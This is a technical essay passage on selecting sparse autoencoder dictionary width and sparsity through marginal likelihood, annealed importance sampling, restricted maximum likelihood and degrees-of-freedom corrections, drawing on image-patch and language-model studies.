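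The bound is a poor guide to sparsity because the gap between F and the evidence depends on α. When the codes are nearly Gaussian, the true posterior has a single peak, which a single-peaked q fits well. But when the codes are sparse and there are more atoms than dimensions, several combinations of atoms can explain the same patch, so the posterior has several peaks and q misses most of them. The bound therefore favours models that are less sparse than the true one.

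To compare sparsities, Berkes and colleagues used annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal published in 2001. The obvious way to estimate the evidence is to draw codes from the prior and average how well they fit, but almost no random code fits a given patch. Neal's method moves gradually from the prior to the posterior through the distributions

$$p_\beta(z) \propto p(z)\,p(x \mid z)^{\beta}, \qquad 0=\beta_0<\beta_1<\dots<\beta_J=1$$

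Each run goes as follows:

1. Draw a code from the prior, where β is zero, and set a weight to 1.
2. Raise β to its next value and multiply the weight by the likelihood p(x | z) of the current code, raised to the power of the increase in β.
3. Move the code by a random step that leaves the new distribution unchanged. Berkes and colleagues used Gibbs sampling, which redraws groups of unknowns in turn given all the others.
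4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The average weight over many runs estimates the evidence without bias, because each multiplication contributes, on average, the ratio between the normalising constants of two neighbouring distributions, and the product of those ratios is p(x). Berkes and colleagues used 300 distributions, with 50 β values spaced evenly between 0 and 0.01 and 250 spaced geometrically from 0.01 to 1, so the steps were smallest near the prior.

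The first test of the procedure used artificial data with known answers. Three sources with α = 2.5 generated 3,000 points in two dimensions, and the model started with seven components. ARD kept three components at every sparsity tested except the sparsest, α = 2.1, where it kept five. Choosing α by free energy gave values that were too high, while choosing it by annealed importance sampling gave values close to the true one.

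A harder test used artificial patches generated from dictionaries of known size, which had been fitted to natural images. ARD recovered the dictionary's size when it had between 0.5 and 2 times as many atoms as dimensions, but found too few atoms when it had between 2.5 and 3 times as many.

On real patches, the free-energy estimate of the evidence rose as the codes became less sparse, up to about α = 5, then levelled off and fell. The estimate from annealed importance sampling instead rose steadily as the codes became sparser, and the best model had α = 2.09. At every sparsity, ARD kept only 1 to 1.3 times as many atoms as dimensions, at most 47 of the initial 108, and it kept slightly more in sparser models. Berkes and colleagues concluded that the best model is very sparse but only modestly overcomplete, and that much larger dictionaries with this prior may overfit.

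The marginal likelihood was still rising at the sparsest setting Berkes and colleagues tried, so their result favors sparser priors but doesn't identify the best sparsity. That setting is close to α = 2, where the prior's variance becomes infinite. They warn that the Student-t distribution may distort the model there, because it implies a few values far larger than real images contain.

The width result has a different weakness, because annealed importance sampling corrected the choice of sparsity but the number of atoms came from the variational stage. A poster on the same work, *Finding the optimal sparse, overcomplete model for natural images by model selection*, describes an additional bias of the bound towards complete dictionaries, which have as many atoms as dimensions. The posterior of a larger dictionary has more peaks, which makes the bound looser. Berkes and colleagues argue that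 this bias can't explain their result, because the same procedure found dictionaries considerably larger than 1.3 times the number of dimensions on artificial data. Their argument is reasonable if real patches resemble the artificial ones, whose codes came from the model's own prior.

### A different prior gives a different width

Berkes and colleagues also tried a second family of sparse priors and again got a very sparse, modestly overcomplete model, with lower evidence than the Student-t prior gave. Both families have a fixed shape with one adjustable parameter, but later work let the data determine the shape.

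*Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler* (Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge, 2012) fits the linear model using Gibbs sampling instead of a variational approximation. It draws codes from the true posterior and updates the dictionary to fit them. It gives each latent its own prior, a mixture of ten zero-mean Gaussians with different variances, and learns these priors along with the dictionary.

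With the prior fixed to a Laplace distribution, the same algorithm learned a dictionary that was barely overcomplete. With learned priors, the dictionary had three to four times as many atoms as dimensions. Both versions used the sampler, so the difference must come from the prior and not the variational bound. The learned priors had a tall spike near zero and occasional large values. They resembled the spike-and-slab distribution, which mixes exact zeros with a broad spread of active values. SAE codes are much closer to this distribution than to a Laplace prior.

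Theis and colleagues then estimated the evidence for 10,000 test patches by annealed importance sampling, using 300 intermediate distributions and 300 runs per patch. Increasing the dictionary from one to two times the number of dimensions raised the evidence substantially, but going to three or four times raised it very little. With learned priors, the evidence therefore favours more atoms, but because the curve is nearly flat beyond a ratio of two, small errors in the estimates could move its peak a long way. Theis and colleagues also note that the estimator tends to underestimate the evidence for this kind of model. If that error grows with dictionary size, as seems likely, it would again favour smaller dictionaries.

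In their comparison with other models, a single Gaussian whose overall scale varies from patch to patch scored higher than the overcomplete linear model, despite having very few parameters and no dictionary of parts. It scored well because it captures how the coefficients in a patch tend to be large or small together, which a prior with independent latents excludes. Choosing strictly by marginal likelihood would therefore have meant giving up the dictionary.

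### Variational SAEs

The variational approach can be extended to language models. In a variational SAE, the encoder produces a mean μ and a variance for each latent, and training samples the code from the resulting Gaussian. The loss adds β times the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian prior. Because the noise limits the information each latent can carry, Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, hypothesised that the dictionary would learn more general features. They tested this on a one-layer language model with 512-dimensional activations, using 2,048 latents and k = 256.

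By default, public implementations fix the variance at 1 and never draw a random code. The KL term is then exactly half the squared length of μ, so the model is a TopK SAE with an added L2 penalty. Baker and Li confirmed this by training both versions. The results clearly differed at first, but after they matched five implementation details, such as the initial scale of the decoder, explained variance differed by only 0.0003.

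That version's "variational" loss is not a bound on the evidence because it does not average over codes. The penalty may even work against pruning, since, as Baker and Li point out, it favours spreading one direction over several latents. The squared penalty is proportional to c² if one latent carries a component of size c, but to c²/2 if two latents with the same direction carry half each.

With sampling switched on and the variances learned, the variational SAE reconstructed much worse than an ordinary TopK SAE. Its explained variance was 0.329 at the smallest positive KL weight tested, compared with 0.900 for the TopK SAE. Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.351, which closed 3.9% of the gap. Sampling accounted for the remaining 96.1%.

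The noise lowered explained variance by changing which latents were active. The smallest noise the variational design allowed was 80 to 540 times larger than the gap between the last latent selected and the first one left out in a trained TopK SAE without noise. When Baker and Li encoded the same token twice in one trained model, the overlap between the two sets of active latents was 0.109 on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets 0.067. Reducing the noise to the minimum raised explained variance to 0.749, still well below 0.900.

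JumpReLU failed differently, because its learned thresholds could not hold the target sparsity. At the highest noise level, L0 fell to 122 against a target of 256. Baker and Li studied one small model at one layer, with one width and one target sparsity, so the figures may not carry over to larger SAEs. But in an SAE of any size, adding Gaussian noise to every latent just before a hard cutoff will change which latents are selected whenever those near the cutoff are closely spaced. Baker and Li suggest making the selection itself random, or using a prior that gives some probability to exact zeros.

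### What BeFOND computes

BeFOND, the probabilistic SAE by Vafaii and colleagues, takes the second route. Each latent is either on or off, and the length of its atom determines how much it contributes. For each token and latent, BeFOND estimates a probability q_j that latent j is on, and it compares this with π_j, the share of tokens on which the latent is usually on. If every coordinate has the same noise variance σ², the quantity to minimise for one token is, apart from a constant,

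$$\frac{\|x-Dq\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \|d_j\|_2^2\,q_j(1-q_j)+\frac d2\ln\sigma^2+\beta\sum_j\left[q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{\pi_j}+(1-q_j)\ln\frac{1-q_j}{1-\pi_j}\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds the error from uncertainty about which latents are on, and it is zero when every q_j is 0 or 1. The third penalizes a large noise variance, which would otherwise reduce the penalty for a bad fit. The last is the KL divergence from the prior. With β = 1 and a fixed prior, the total is an upper bound on the negative log evidence for that dictionary. The formula already includes the average over codes, so BeFOND needs no random draws and avoids the problem that ruined the sampled variational SAEs.

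The formula also gives the penalty for a wider dictionary. Suppose 32 of 16,384 latents are active for each token, so that π is 1/512. Each active latent then adds a penalty of ln 512, or 6.2 nats. Doubling the width while keeping 32 latents active halves π and adds ln 2 to each latent's penalty, or 22 nats per token. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the third term falls by 22 nats if the reconstruction error falls by just 1.9% and σ² falls with it.

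Under the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, this first doubling would lower the error by about 6.5%, a gain of 77 nats. Another doubling at a million latents would still gain about 55 nats. The law describes a different model and a different type of SAE, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They suggest that the penalty for codes wouldn't rule out widening a dictionary at the sizes now in use. The dictionary itself adds a further penalty, but its total is fixed, so it shrinks per token as the training data grow.

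Vafaii and colleagues set the width, β and a target length for the atoms by hand, then compared the results on benchmarks. They did not use the free energy to choose the width. The table gives their settings and scores for Gemma-2-2B on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute can be edited without disturbing others.

| Width | β | Target atom length | BeFOND score | BatchTopK score | BeFOND's training time, as a multiple of BatchTopK's |
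|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 1 | 4 | 0.786 | 0.729 | 12 |
| 65k | 1 | 1.5 | 0.814 | 0.745 | 13 |
| 131k | 1 | 0.75 | 0.816 | 0.751 | 13 |
| 524k | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.827 | 0.748 | 14 |

BeFOND's score kept rising with width, while BatchTopK's levelled off. With 524,000 latents, BeFOND needed only about 6 million training tokens to match an older Google SAE, trained on 8 billion, at detecting concepts with a single latent. These are good results for a probabilistic SAE, but they don't show that its free energy can identify the right width, because the largest dictionary scored best and no wider one was tried.

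Synthetic data gave a cleaner test of whether BeFOND finds the right directions. With 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, the average match between BeFOND's learned directions and the true ones was 0.898. Among the other methods with standard training recipes, matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over, did best at 0.813, while a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.536. Recipes designed to keep latents active raised BatchTopK to 0.812 and JumpReLU to 0.861, the closest any other method came to BeFOND. The SAEs in this test were given exactly as many latents as there were features, so their width did not have to be chosen.

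As implemented, the free energy would also be hard to compare across widths, because β and the atom lengths change from row to row of the table and because the method uses what Vafaii and colleagues call a rolling prior. After each update, the current belief about the token becomes the prior for the next update, so the free energy penalizes only the latest change in belief. With exact updates, this would count the same token's evidence again at every step. They acknowledge that the result is not ordinary conditioning on one observation. The rolling prior may help BeFOND find good codes, but the final free energy no longer bounds the marginal likelihood.

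### Obstacles of cost and of principle

Computing the evidence accurately takes a lot of computation. With 300 distributions and 300 runs, Theis and colleagues needed 90,000 sampling steps per patch. Each step builds a d × d matrix from the whole dictionary. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, building this matrix once takes over a thousand times as many multiplications as one pass through an SAE's encoder. Averaging over the dictionary as well would take far more computation, and neither Theis and colleagues nor Vafaii and colleagues attempted it.

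Estimating the evidence could take less computation. The estimate needs only a sample of tokens, faster samplers may exist, and BeFOND shows that a sensible choice of prior can make the average over codes easy to approximate. A better approximation would also reduce the bias of variational bounds. Until then, comparing bounds across widths is risky because the gap between the bound and the evidence probably changes with width.

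The choice of dictionary width depends on the prior, and more computing power would not change that. Theis and colleagues got a barely overcomplete dictionary with one prior and a three to four times overcomplete one with another, using the same images and algorithm. We can use the data to choose between priors, but only among those that someone has specified, and all the priors discussed here treat latents as independent.

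The noise model is also a problem in principle. The gain of 77 nats in the example above assumes that the reconstruction error is independent noise in 2,304 coordinates. But the error is structure that the dictionary has missed, and errors in different coordinates are probably correlated. Counting each coordinate as separate evidence exaggerates the benefit of every small improvement and so favours wider dictionaries, as does counting neighbouring tokens separately.

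The image patches also show that higher evidence need not mean better interpretability, since the model without a dictionary of parts had the higher evidence. The two may still agree within one family of SAEs, and synthetic data could test this directly. One could train BeFOND at several widths with a fixed prior, β = 1 and atom lengths learned from the data, and check whether the free energy is lowest near the true number of features. If the minimum were far from that number even with sparse codes and known features, there would be little reason to trust the free energy on a language model.

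## Restricted maximum likelihood

A model's fitted parameters absorb some of the noise in the data, so its residuals understate the noise variance σ². Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this when estimating variances. SAEs have the same problem because they fit new codes for every token. Their reconstruction error understates σ², and every earlier formula for λ depends on σ².

### From one mean to many

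Given n numbers from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance σ², maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean. This is too small on average, because the sample mean minimises the sum of squared distances. The expected sum is (n − 1)σ², so dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias. *Marginal likelihood* (Breheny, 2024), a set of lecture notes, derives the same divisor by maximising the likelihood of the sum of squares alone, whose distribution depends on σ² but not on the mean.

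With 100 numbers the bias is 1%, and it vanishes as the sample grows. In 1948, Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described a case in which the bias remains. The data are n pairs of numbers. Each pair has its own unknown mean, but all the numbers share the variance σ². The fitted mean of a pair is its midpoint, so the pair's sum of squares is half the squared difference between its two numbers. This sum of squares averages σ². Maximum likelihood divides the total over all pairs by the 2n observations, so it converges to σ²/2. REML uses only the differences within pairs, which don't depend on the means. It divides the same total by n and converges to σ².

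Breheny simulated 100 such pairs with a true variance of 1 and a predictor whose slope also had to be estimated. Maximum likelihood with a separate mean for each pair estimated the variance at 0.48, while an analysis of the differences estimated it at 0.97. A mixed model, which assumed that the means were normally distributed and averaged over them, estimated it at 0.98 and also estimated the slope more precisely. But the mixed model assumes that the means are unrelated to the predictor. When Breheny made the predictor depend on the means, the mixed model estimated the slope at 1.42 instead of the true value of 1, while the analysis of differences estimated it at 1.04. Averaging over unknowns uses more of the data than removing them does, but it relies on the assumed distribution.

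*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) attributes the problem to an ill-defined model rather than to maximum likelihood, which it argues works once the model is recast. Even so, treating each pair's mean as an ordinary parameter gives the wrong variance. Jiang (1996), in *REML Estimation*, showed more generally that REML and maximum likelihood end up agreeing if the number of fixed effects stays bounded as the data grow, but that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong variance if the number keeps growing. REML still converges to the right variance in that case under fairly mild conditions, even when the data aren't normal. The number of codes in an SAE grows with the number of tokens, so more training data won't remove the bias.

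### The restricted likelihood

The general setting is the linear mixed model

$$y = X\beta + Zu + \varepsilon$$

In this formula X and Z are known design matrices, not activations and codes. The vector β holds p fixed effects, u holds the random effects, and V is the covariance matrix of y that u and the noise ε produce together. Karl (2026), in *Motivating REML via Prediction-Error Covariances in EM Updates for Linear Mixed Models*, gives the REML log-likelihood, which one can write as

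$$\ell_{\text{REML}} = -\tfrac12\Big[\ln|V| + r^{\top}V^{-1}r + \ln|X^{\top}V^{-1}X| + (n-p)\ln 2\pi\Big]$$

where r = y − Xβ̂ is what remains after fitting the fixed effects. The first two terms also appear in the ordinary log-likelihood. The determinant of XᵀV⁻¹X is the addition.

XᵀV⁻¹X is the inverse of the covariance matrix of β̂, so its determinant is small when β is estimated imprecisely. Larger variances make the estimate less precise, which lowers the determinant and raises the restricted likelihood. The extra term thus raises the variance estimates and offsets their bias. This term comes from averaging the likelihood over β with a flat (uniform) prior. The average equals the likelihood at the best β times the volume of β values that fit the data about as well, and that volume is proportional to |XᵀV⁻¹X| to the power −½.

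Without random effects, V is σ²I and the formula reduces, apart from constants, to

$$-\tfrac12\left[(n-p)\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{\text{RSS}}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

where RSS is the residual sum of squares. The maximum is at σ² = RSS/(n − p), which gives the divisor n − 1 when the only fixed effect is a mean.

REML can set a penalty, but because of the flat prior it can't choose how many fixed effects to include. Measuring the fixed effects in units half as large divides the determinant by 4 to the power p. That doesn't affect comparisons between models with the same p, but it makes comparisons between models with different numbers of fixed effects arbitrary. Wood (2011), in *Fast stable restricted maximum likelihood and marginal likelihood estimation*, therefore recommends ordinary marginal likelihood for comparing models whose fixed effects differ.

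Removing bias can make an estimate less accurate. When estimating the variance σ² from ten independent normal draws, dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.22σ⁴, while dividing by n gives 0.19σ⁴. Longford's *On the inefficiency of the restricted maximum likelihood* finds the same trade-off in some balanced mixed models.

### Smoothing splines as mixed models

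REML can choose a penalty because many penalised fits are mixed models in another notation. The standard example is a smooth curve s fitted to n noisy points by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_i \{y_i - s(x_i)\}^2 + \lambda\int \{s''(t)\}^2\,dt$$

The integral of the squared second derivative measures how much the curve bends. Krivobokova (2012), in *Smoothing parameter selection in two frameworks for penalized splines*, writes s as a straight line plus many functions that let it bend at chosen points, called knots. A straight line has no second derivative, so the penalty ignores its intercept and slope, and these become the fixed effects. The coefficients of the bending functions become random effects with a variance proportional to σᵤ². The curve that minimises the expression is then the best linear prediction in the mixed model, with

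$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\sigma_u^2}$$

This is the variance ratio from the Gaussian prior, divided by n because the misfit is an average. REML estimates the two variances and so determines λ. If the points show no more curvature than noise would produce, the estimate of σᵤ² falls to zero, λ becomes infinite and the fit is a straight line.

*Automatic Search Intervals for the Smoothing Parameter in Penalized Splines* (2022) shows that, after some preparation, computing the REML score for a trial λ takes work proportional only to the number of coefficients. The number of knots matters little once there are enough of them. In Krivobokova's simulations, accuracy barely changed beyond about 15 to 20 knots, because λ controlled the complexity. Choosing a generous width and leaving the rest to the penalty may not work as well for SAEs, because adding atoms can change all the others, whereas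 adding knots only refines functions that the analyst has specified in advance.

### REML against generalised cross-validation

The main alternative is generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, studied for ridge regression. It approximates the error of predicting each observation from the others, without refitting the model each time. The score to minimise is

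$$\text{GCV}(\lambda) = \frac{n\,\text{RSS}}{(n-\nu)^2}$$

where ν is the effective number of parameters at that λ. Reiss and Ogden (2009), in *Smoothing parameter selection for a class of semiparametric linear models*, showed that the equations for REML and GCV have a similar form, and found a condition under which both give the same λ. By Wood's account, they also found that in finite samples GCV's choice of λ varies more and its score is more likely to have several minima. The GCV score often changes little when λ becomes too small, so chance can easily lead it to an overfitted curve.

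Wood fitted sums of smooth functions to simulated data sets of 400 observations, with 200 trials for each of five types of data. When about half the variance was noise, REML had a lower mean squared error for all five types than GCV, or than AIC where the noise scale was known. A small share of the GCV and AIC fits overfitted badly. When only 5% of the variance was noise, ordinary marginal likelihood did best, and REML was slightly worse but still better than GCV and AIC.

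The results in *A Comparison of GCV and GML for Choosing the Smoothing Parameter* (Wahba, 1985) favour GCV over REML, which Wahba calls generalised maximum likelihood (GML). If the true curve is smoother than the penalty assumes, REML smooths too little, and its prediction error falls more slowly than GCV's as the sample grows. If the true curve is rough, the two methods behave alike in large samples. In simulations with smooth curves, the results were mixed with 32 points, but GCV was somewhat better with 64 and clearly better with 128.

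Krivobokova's comparison of REML with Mallows' Cp, a close relative of GCV, helps to reconcile these findings. For a sine curve with 1,000 points, the λ chosen by Cp had about 480 times the variance of the λ chosen by REML. Cp still gave more accurate curves, because REML's λ was consistently too small. REML did better than Cp when the penalty used the fourth derivative, which suits smoother curves, instead of the second. On data about the growth of 4,651 Kenyan children, Cp chose more complex curves as the number of knots rose, while REML's choice changed much less. But even REML's curve had implausible bumps until the penalty used the sixth derivative.

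REML can also smooth too much. In *Selection Criteria for Scatterplot Smoothers*, Efron (2001) generated 600 data sets from the model that REML assumes, using curves with five effective parameters. The typical error in estimating that number was 1.32 for REML and 2.70 for Cp. But REML reduced the curve to a straight line in 44 of the 600 data sets, and Cp did not do so in 19 of those 44.

Many statisticians now prefer REML when they care more about the shape of an effect than about prediction. *Method* (2025), a guide to smoothing models for livestock science, gives this reason and adds that GCV tends to smooth too little. People who interpret SAEs have similar priorities but much more data. With billions of tokens, random variation in λ is a minor concern, so REML's main advantage, reducing that variation, matters less. But the error from a wrong prior doesn't shrink as tokens accumulate,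 and the usual priors for SAE codes fit real codes poorly.

### Counting the codes

The simplest way to carry REML over to an SAE is to hold the dictionary and the set of active latents fixed. Each token then supplies d numbers, and least squares fits k codes to them. The codes act as fixed effects, and the residual can vary in only d − k directions, so for independent noise of equal variance in every coordinate,

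$$E\,\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 = (d-k)\,\sigma^2$$

Dividing the squared error by d gives a variance that is too low by the fraction k/d. REML corrects this by dividing by d − k instead. For k = 64 and d = 768, the bias is about 8%, and REML divides by 704. The Neyman-Scott problem is the case d = 2 and k = 1. For Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions, the bias would be about 4% at k = 100 and 17% at k = 400.

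The correction matters when comparing sparsities. If the activations were pure noise, doubling k from 64 to 128 atoms chosen in advance would lower the squared error by 9% but leave the corrected variance unchanged. The effect on λ is modest. When the penalty counts active latents, the threshold for keeping a latent is the square root of λ, so an 8% error in σ² moves the threshold by about 4%.

Using d − k is a useful first correction, but it doesn't give an unbiased noise variance for a trained SAE. The SAE chooses its active latents using the same token it reconstructs, so the fit absorbs additional noise. L1 shrinkage and the encoder's amortisation gap both increase the residual. The residual is also mostly lack of fit, so it may not be equally large in every direction.

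Averaging over the codes makes this correction unnecessary. In a Gaussian factor model with k factors and equal noise in every coordinate, the maximum-likelihood noise variance is the average of the d − k smallest eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, so the divisor d − k appears without REML. With a known dictionary and random codes, the offset b_pre is the only remaining fixed effect, so REML would replace the number of tokens N with N − 1, which makes no practical difference.

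### Sparse priors

The integral over the codes is harder under the exponential prior that corresponds to the L1 penalty than under a Gaussian prior. It reduces to a standard function for a single atom, but with many overlapping atoms it covers the region where every code is positive and has no general formula.

For other models without an exact integral, Wood uses a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the peak as in MacKay's evidence framework. This works well for smoothing because the number of coefficients can grow much more slowly than the number of observations. In an SAE, each token adds only d numbers but m new codes. Most codes at the peak are also exactly zero, where the function ends abruptly instead of curving down on both sides. A Gaussian fits poorly there, and the error recurs at every token.

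Another option is to update the penalty repeatedly while fitting the model. *Efficient smoothness selection for nonparametric Markov-switching models via quasi restricted maximum likelihood* (2024) does this for models in which a hidden state changes over time. This avoids a separate fit for each candidate penalty, but such updates are generally not guaranteed to converge to a fixed λ. In Wood's simulations, an older method of this kind failed in 7 to 22 of 200 trials for four of the five types of data. SAE training would add another difficulty because the dictionary changes at the same time as the penalty.

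### An unknown dictionary

REML can remove fixed effects because they enter the model linearly, through a known matrix. In an SAE, the unknown dictionary multiplies unknown codes. If the codes were known, the dictionary would be a set of ordinary regression coefficients, m for each coordinate of x, and REML would divide the residual sum of squares by N − m instead of N. REML could remove the codes if the dictionary were known, but no fixed linear transformation of the activations removes both.

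A REML analogue therefore has to average over the dictionary as well as the codes. If every atom has length 1, a natural prior makes all directions equally likely. Unlike a flat prior on regression coefficients, this prior is a proper probability distribution, so results for different widths are comparable. The calculation then gives the evidence for a width m from the previous section, with the same obstacles. The correction for the dictionary is small on average because the dictionary is much smaller than the training data, but it could be large for an atom fitted to only a few tokens.

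### A feasible first test

Nobody appears to have chosen an SAE's width or sparsity by REML. A first attempt could freeze the dictionary and the active sets of a trained SAE and model each token as

$$x_n = b + \sum_{j\in A_n} d_j\,(\mu_j + u_{nj}) + \varepsilon_n$$

Here Aₙ is the set of latents active on token n, μⱼ is the average value of latent j when it is active, and uₙⱼ is the deviation from that average on token n, with variance τⱼ². Because the atoms and active sets are known, this is an ordinary linear mixed model, with b and the μⱼ as fixed effects.

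Karl describes a simple way to fit such models that alternates between predicting the random effects and updating the variances. Each new variance is the average squared prediction plus an allowance for the prediction's uncertainty, which under REML includes the uncertainty from estimating the fixed effects. Wood and Fasiolo (2016) give updates that tend to converge faster and can handle many variances. REML would matter most for rare latents. If a latent is active on only ten tokens and the noise is small, maximum likelihood underestimates its variance by about 10%.

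The test should begin with synthetic activations whose variances are known. Estimating the variances first with the true active sets and then with sets selected by an encoder would show how much the selection biases the estimates. On a real language model, one could compare the penalty implied by the estimated variances with the penalty that works best on held-out tokens. One couldn't use this test to choose the width, because each additional latent adds a fixed effect.

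Gaussian factor models offer a separate starting point for testing width selection, because the average over codes is exact and only the average over the dictionary needs approximating. One could generate data with 20 factors in 100 dimensions and check whether the fully averaged likelihood is highest at 20. If so, this would show that averaging over the dictionary can work when there are fewer atoms than dimensions, but testing wider dictionaries requires sparse codes.

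## Effective degrees of freedom

Dividing an SAE's squared error by d − k doesn't fully correct the estimate of the noise variance, because which k latents are active depends on the token being fitted. Effective degrees of freedom measure how closely a fit follows the noise in its own data, including the effect of selecting the latents. GCV and the information criteria AIC and BIC use this count.

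### Two definitions

Suppose the data are n numbers, written as a vector y, and each is a fixed mean plus independent noise of variance σ². For one token, y would be the activation vector and n would be d. Many methods produce fitted values ŷ = Hy, where the smoothing matrix H doesn't depend on y. The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the amount by which the i-th fitted value moves when its own data point moves by one unit. For these linear fits, the degrees of freedom are the sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace:

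$$\mathrm{df} = \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Least squares with p linearly independent predictors has a trace of p. Replacing each point with the average of itself and its nine nearest neighbours has a trace of n/10, because each point has a weight of one tenth in its own fitted value. For ridge regression, H is X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, and the trace is

$$\mathrm{df} = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}$$

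where the singular values sⱼ measure how much the predictors vary along p perpendicular directions. A direction with sⱼ² equal to λ counts as half a parameter.

In 1986, Bradley Efron gave a definition that works for any fit, linear or not:

$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

The covariance definition of effective degrees of freedom measures how much each fitted value moves with its own data point when the noise is redrawn and the model is refitted many times. For a linear fit ŷ = Hy, the covariance of ŷᵢ and yᵢ is σ²Hᵢᵢ, because the noise in different points is independent. Summing these covariances and dividing by σ² gives tr(H), so the covariance and trace definitions agree for every linear fit, including ridge regression.

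The covariance matters because it determines how far the training error understates the error on fresh data. If y′ is a new draw with the same means as y,

$$E\|y'-\hat y\|^2 - E\|y-\hat y\|^2 = 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}$$

Statisticians call the left-hand side the optimism of the fit. Mallows' Cp therefore adds 2σ² df to the training error to estimate the error on fresh data.

### Why the lasso pays nothing extra for choosing

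The lasso is regression with an L1 penalty. Finding the best L1 code for a token with a fixed dictionary is a lasso problem in which the atoms are the predictors and the coefficients are non-negative. *On the "Degrees of Freedom" of the Lasso* (Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2007) proves that the lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of nonzero coefficients. The proof requires linearly independent predictors, which excludes any dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. *Degrees of Freedom in Lasso Problems* (Tibshirani and Taylor, 2012) removes this condition and proves that the degrees of freedom equal the expected number of linearly independent predictors among those with nonzero coefficients. Both results assume Gaussian noise, fixed predictors and a fixed λ. The same argument works when the coefficients must be non-negative.

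The result is surprising because the lasso uses the data to choose its predictors. Zou and colleagues point out that if one picks the predictor most correlated with y and fits only its coefficient, the fit has more than one degree of freedom. The lasso avoids this extra cost through shrinkage. For an active set A, with the signs of its coefficients in a vector s, the lasso's coefficients are

$$\hat\beta_A = (X_A^{\top}X_A)^{-1}\left(X_A^{\top}y - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,s\right)$$

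A small change in y almost never changes A or s, so the shrinkage term stays constant and the fit moves exactly as least squares on A would. Each active predictor contributes one degree of freedom. When a new predictor enters, its coefficient grows smoothly from zero, so the fit never jumps. If the noise is also Gaussian, then by Stein's lemma the degrees of freedom equal the average of the summed derivatives ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ, which here is the average size of A.

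Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, describes this as the search adding exactly as many degrees of freedom as the shrinkage removes. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, divide the total differently. They write the lasso as a ridge regression whose penalty weights depend on the data, and attribute to the search the degrees of freedom that the trace of that ridge fit doesn't count. Under this division, the search accounts for some of the lasso's degrees of freedom, but the total is the same.

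### The cost of choosing without shrinkage

The cancellation is easiest to see with 1,000 independent coefficients that are pure noise with variance 1. Setting every coefficient between −2 and 2 to zero leaves about 45 nonzero. Soft thresholding, which is the lasso for orthogonal predictors, also moves each of the remaining coefficients towards zero by 2. Hard thresholding leaves them unchanged, as does subset selection with a fixed penalty per coefficient.

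Since the means are zero and the variance is 1, each coefficient's degrees of freedom are the average of y times ŷ. With φ for the normal density, hard thresholding gives

$$E\big[y^2;\,|y|>2\big] = P(|y|>2) + 4\varphi(2) = 0.0455 + 0.2160$$

Suppose each coefficient is standard normal noise and the threshold is 2, so a coefficient exceeds the threshold in absolute value with probability 0.0455. Hard thresholding leaves these coefficients unchanged and uses 0.0455 + 4φ(2) = 0.2615 degrees of freedom per coefficient, where φ is the standard normal density. Soft thresholding moves them toward zero by 2, which removes the 4φ(2) = 0.2160 term and leaves 0.0455. For 1,000 coefficients, soft thresholding therefore uses about 45 degrees of freedom and hard thresholding about 260, with the same number of nonzero coefficients.

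Other penalties fall between these two. The adaptive lasso shrinks large coefficients less by making each one's penalty inversely proportional to its least-squares estimate. Bernardi, Canale and Stefanucci (2025), in *Degrees of Freedom in Penalized Regression*, derived the first unbiased estimate of its degrees of freedom. With perpendicular predictors and a penalty strength γ, it is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{df}} = |A| + \gamma\sum_{j\in A}\frac{1}{(\hat\beta_j^{LS})^2}$$

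A coefficient is kept only if its squared least-squares estimate exceeds γ, so each one kept adds between one and two degrees of freedom. Setting γ = 4 puts the cutoff at two standard deviations again. The table compares the three rules on the 1,000 noise coefficients. Both error columns are relative to setting every coefficient to zero, and they add up to twice the degrees of freedom, apart from rounding.

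| Rule | Nonzero | Degrees of freedom | Fall in training error | Rise in error on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft thresholding | 45.5 | 45.5 | 79.5 | 11.5 |
| Adaptive lasso | 45.5 | 79.5 | 125.6 | 33.3 |
| Hard thresholding | 45.5 | 261.5 | 261.5 | 261.5 |

On a standard diabetes data set, Bernardi and colleagues found that using the number of nonzero coefficients instead of the correct degrees of freedom led BIC to choose too strong a penalty for the adaptive lasso. For the group lasso, which penalizes sets of coefficients together, this number errs in the opposite direction, overstating the degrees of freedom, which lie between the number of active groups and the number of active coefficients. Bernardi and colleagues' formulas require more observations than predictors, so they don't apply directly to a dictionary wider than d.

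When the coefficients are not all noise, the cost of hard thresholding depends on how many true values lie near the cutoff. Tibshirani's formula for a cutoff t adds the following to the expected number of nonzero coefficients:

$$\frac{t}{\sigma}\sum_i\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu_i}{\sigma}\right)+\varphi\!\left(\frac{t+\mu_i}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

A coefficient whose true value μᵢ is far above t adds almost nothing, because the noise can't affect whether it survives. One whose true value equals t adds about 0.4t/σ.

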